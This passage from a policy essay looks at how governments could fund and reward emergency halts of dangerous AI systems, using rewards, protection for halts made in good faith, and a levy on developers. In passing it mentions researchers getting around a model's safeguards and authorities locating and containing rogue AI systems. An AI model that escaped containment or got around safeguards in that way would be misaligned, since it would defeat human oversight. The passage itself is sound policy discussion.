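California may take a more cautious approach. CalMatters reported in November 2026 that a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. The company would still decide first, so the power would do little to prevent short delays. The panel also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the developers would presumably pay for that preparation.

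### Paying whoever stops the harm

Governments could pay for halts instead of penalising failures to halt. In an online debate about liability for harms such as gun violence, one participant suggested that the government pay the person who stops a shooting. A government can usually afford a reward, even when the company that would owe damages is bankrupt. The suggestion was about harm in general, and applying it to AI would require deciding how much to pay.

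Another participant objected that nobody can count the deaths that didn't happen. Someone who stops an attack in progress can point to the attacker, but someone who deters an attack by standing nearby has no evidence of having prevented anything. Someone who halts an AI system early has the same problem. A reward based on visible harm would therefore favour people who wait until the danger is obvious and halt too late.

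A reward based on predicted harm could be expensive. In the $500 million example, paying the developer 90% of the expected harm that a halt prevents would lower its threshold from 40% to 4%. But at a probability of 10%, it would receive $45 million for a halt that cost $20 million, which would give it a reason to release dangerous models and then halt them. Reimbursing 90% of the halt's cost would produce the same 4% threshold for $18 million, and the developer would still lose $2 million each time. Officials would have to verify the halt's cost, but that is easier than estimating the harm from a disaster that never happened.

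The government could also limit rewards to outsiders, excluding the company that created the danger. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without help from OpenAI, and researchers at Amazon found the way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. But rewards might lead outsiders to submit weak or invented reports, especially about competitors. Paying only after independent testers confirm the fault would discourage this, but testing takes time, so the reward would have to come after the halt.

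Such payments could suit deployers. Perez points out that banks, hospitals and airlines often notice an AI system's failures before its developer does, but can stop only their own use of it. He wants credible evidence from a deployer to trigger an official evaluation and a reasoned decision within a fixed period. A reward would give a deployer a reason to collect that evidence and would offset part of its losses from the interruption. It would not compensate other deployers that lost the service because of the report.

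### Protection for halts in good faith

A law could also reduce the legal cost of ordering a halt, for example by barring customers from suing a developer or deployer that halted a system on reasonable evidence of serious danger, even if the alarm proved false. This would require no public money, but it would leave customers with the interruption loss.

The legal protection would make developers less likely to halt too late, but perhaps only slightly, because standard contracts already exclude most claims and the protection would not replace lost sales. It would matter more to a developer that had promised to pay a hospital group $10 million for an unexpected outage, or to a software supplier that had guaranteed its clients continuous service.

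This arrangement is the least attractive one for deployers, because it takes away a right to payment that some of them have negotiated. It could also protect developers who withdraw a model for commercial reasons and present the withdrawal as an emergency halt, which insurers might fear. The law could address both concerns by protecting only temporary halts, requiring a written record of the evidence, and preserving refunds for services the customer never received. The law could also let large customers keep a right to a fallback, since providing one doesn't require the developer to keep a dangerous model running.

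Railway law sets a similar limit. Perez notes that pulling a train's emergency stop without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine, so passengers can be wrong about the danger as long as they had good reason to act. The nuclear rule on evacuations also depends on whether the official's decision was reasonable, so legislators already have wording they could adapt.

Employees may need protection more than companies do. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But reporting a danger is different from stopping a model, so an engineer who halts a product for an hour over a false alarm could still fear for their job unless the law or the company's own procedure also protected that decision.

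### A levy for emergency staff

Public authorities need people who can assess an alarm at night and help contain a system when its developer can't. Barnett and colleagues argue that authorities may need their own capacity for emergency shutdown, which includes locating rogue systems, preventing them from spreading, shutting down data centres, and installing circuit breakers in markets, power grids and supply chains. Perez doubts that California and New York are ready, since their reporting laws don't ensure that the office receiving a report has the expertise to intervene.

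Developers could pay a regular charge to fund the capacity for emergency halts. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists funding oversight as one purpose of an AI tax, because monitoring and enforcement need a steady income. It also describes Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund, which would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Because the fund would not pay for halts, the proposal shows only that legislators are considering such charges.

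Nuclear regulation offers a working example of funding through fees. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's professional rate for the 2026 financial year is $337 an hour. An hourly fee suits inspections and licence reviews, which a regulator can schedule and bill. Emergency staff spend most of their time training and waiting, so an annual charge would be a better way to fund them.

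Another possible source of money is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. California's panel has suggested one to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, and the state could collect an emergency levy in the same way. In a hypothetical case where developers spend $100 million a year on audits, a 20% surcharge would cover the full cost of a 40-person team with a $20 million annual budget. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive, so developers might buy fewer unless the law fixed the number. A levy on revenue would avoid that problem. The team's entire budget would be about 0.03% of the revenue of a company that brings in $65 billion a year.

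A developer would owe the levy whether or not a halt occurred, so the levy would not directly affect its decision about whether to halt. The levy could improve the government's decisions, since officials with their own experts can dismiss weak evidence faster and choose a milder method. A team that rarely sees a real emergency might be too eager to act, which is a reason to leave the final decision to someone outside the team.

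The stronger objection is that a regulator may become dependent on the companies that fund it. Auditors already face a similar problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. If the legislature sets the rate and the money passes through the treasury, a levy is safer than a voluntary contract because a developer can't withhold payment from an agency that displeases it.

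Part of a levy could help deployers prepare for halts, although emergency staff would not reimburse them. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be required to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water. A large bank could pay for its own preparation, but a small hospital might have to choose between practising for a halt and treating patients. A grant for the exercise would cost far less than compensating everyone after the hospital's systems stopped. The grant would have to depend on a successful test, because a hospital could otherwise take the money and still have no staff who remembered how to do the work by hand.
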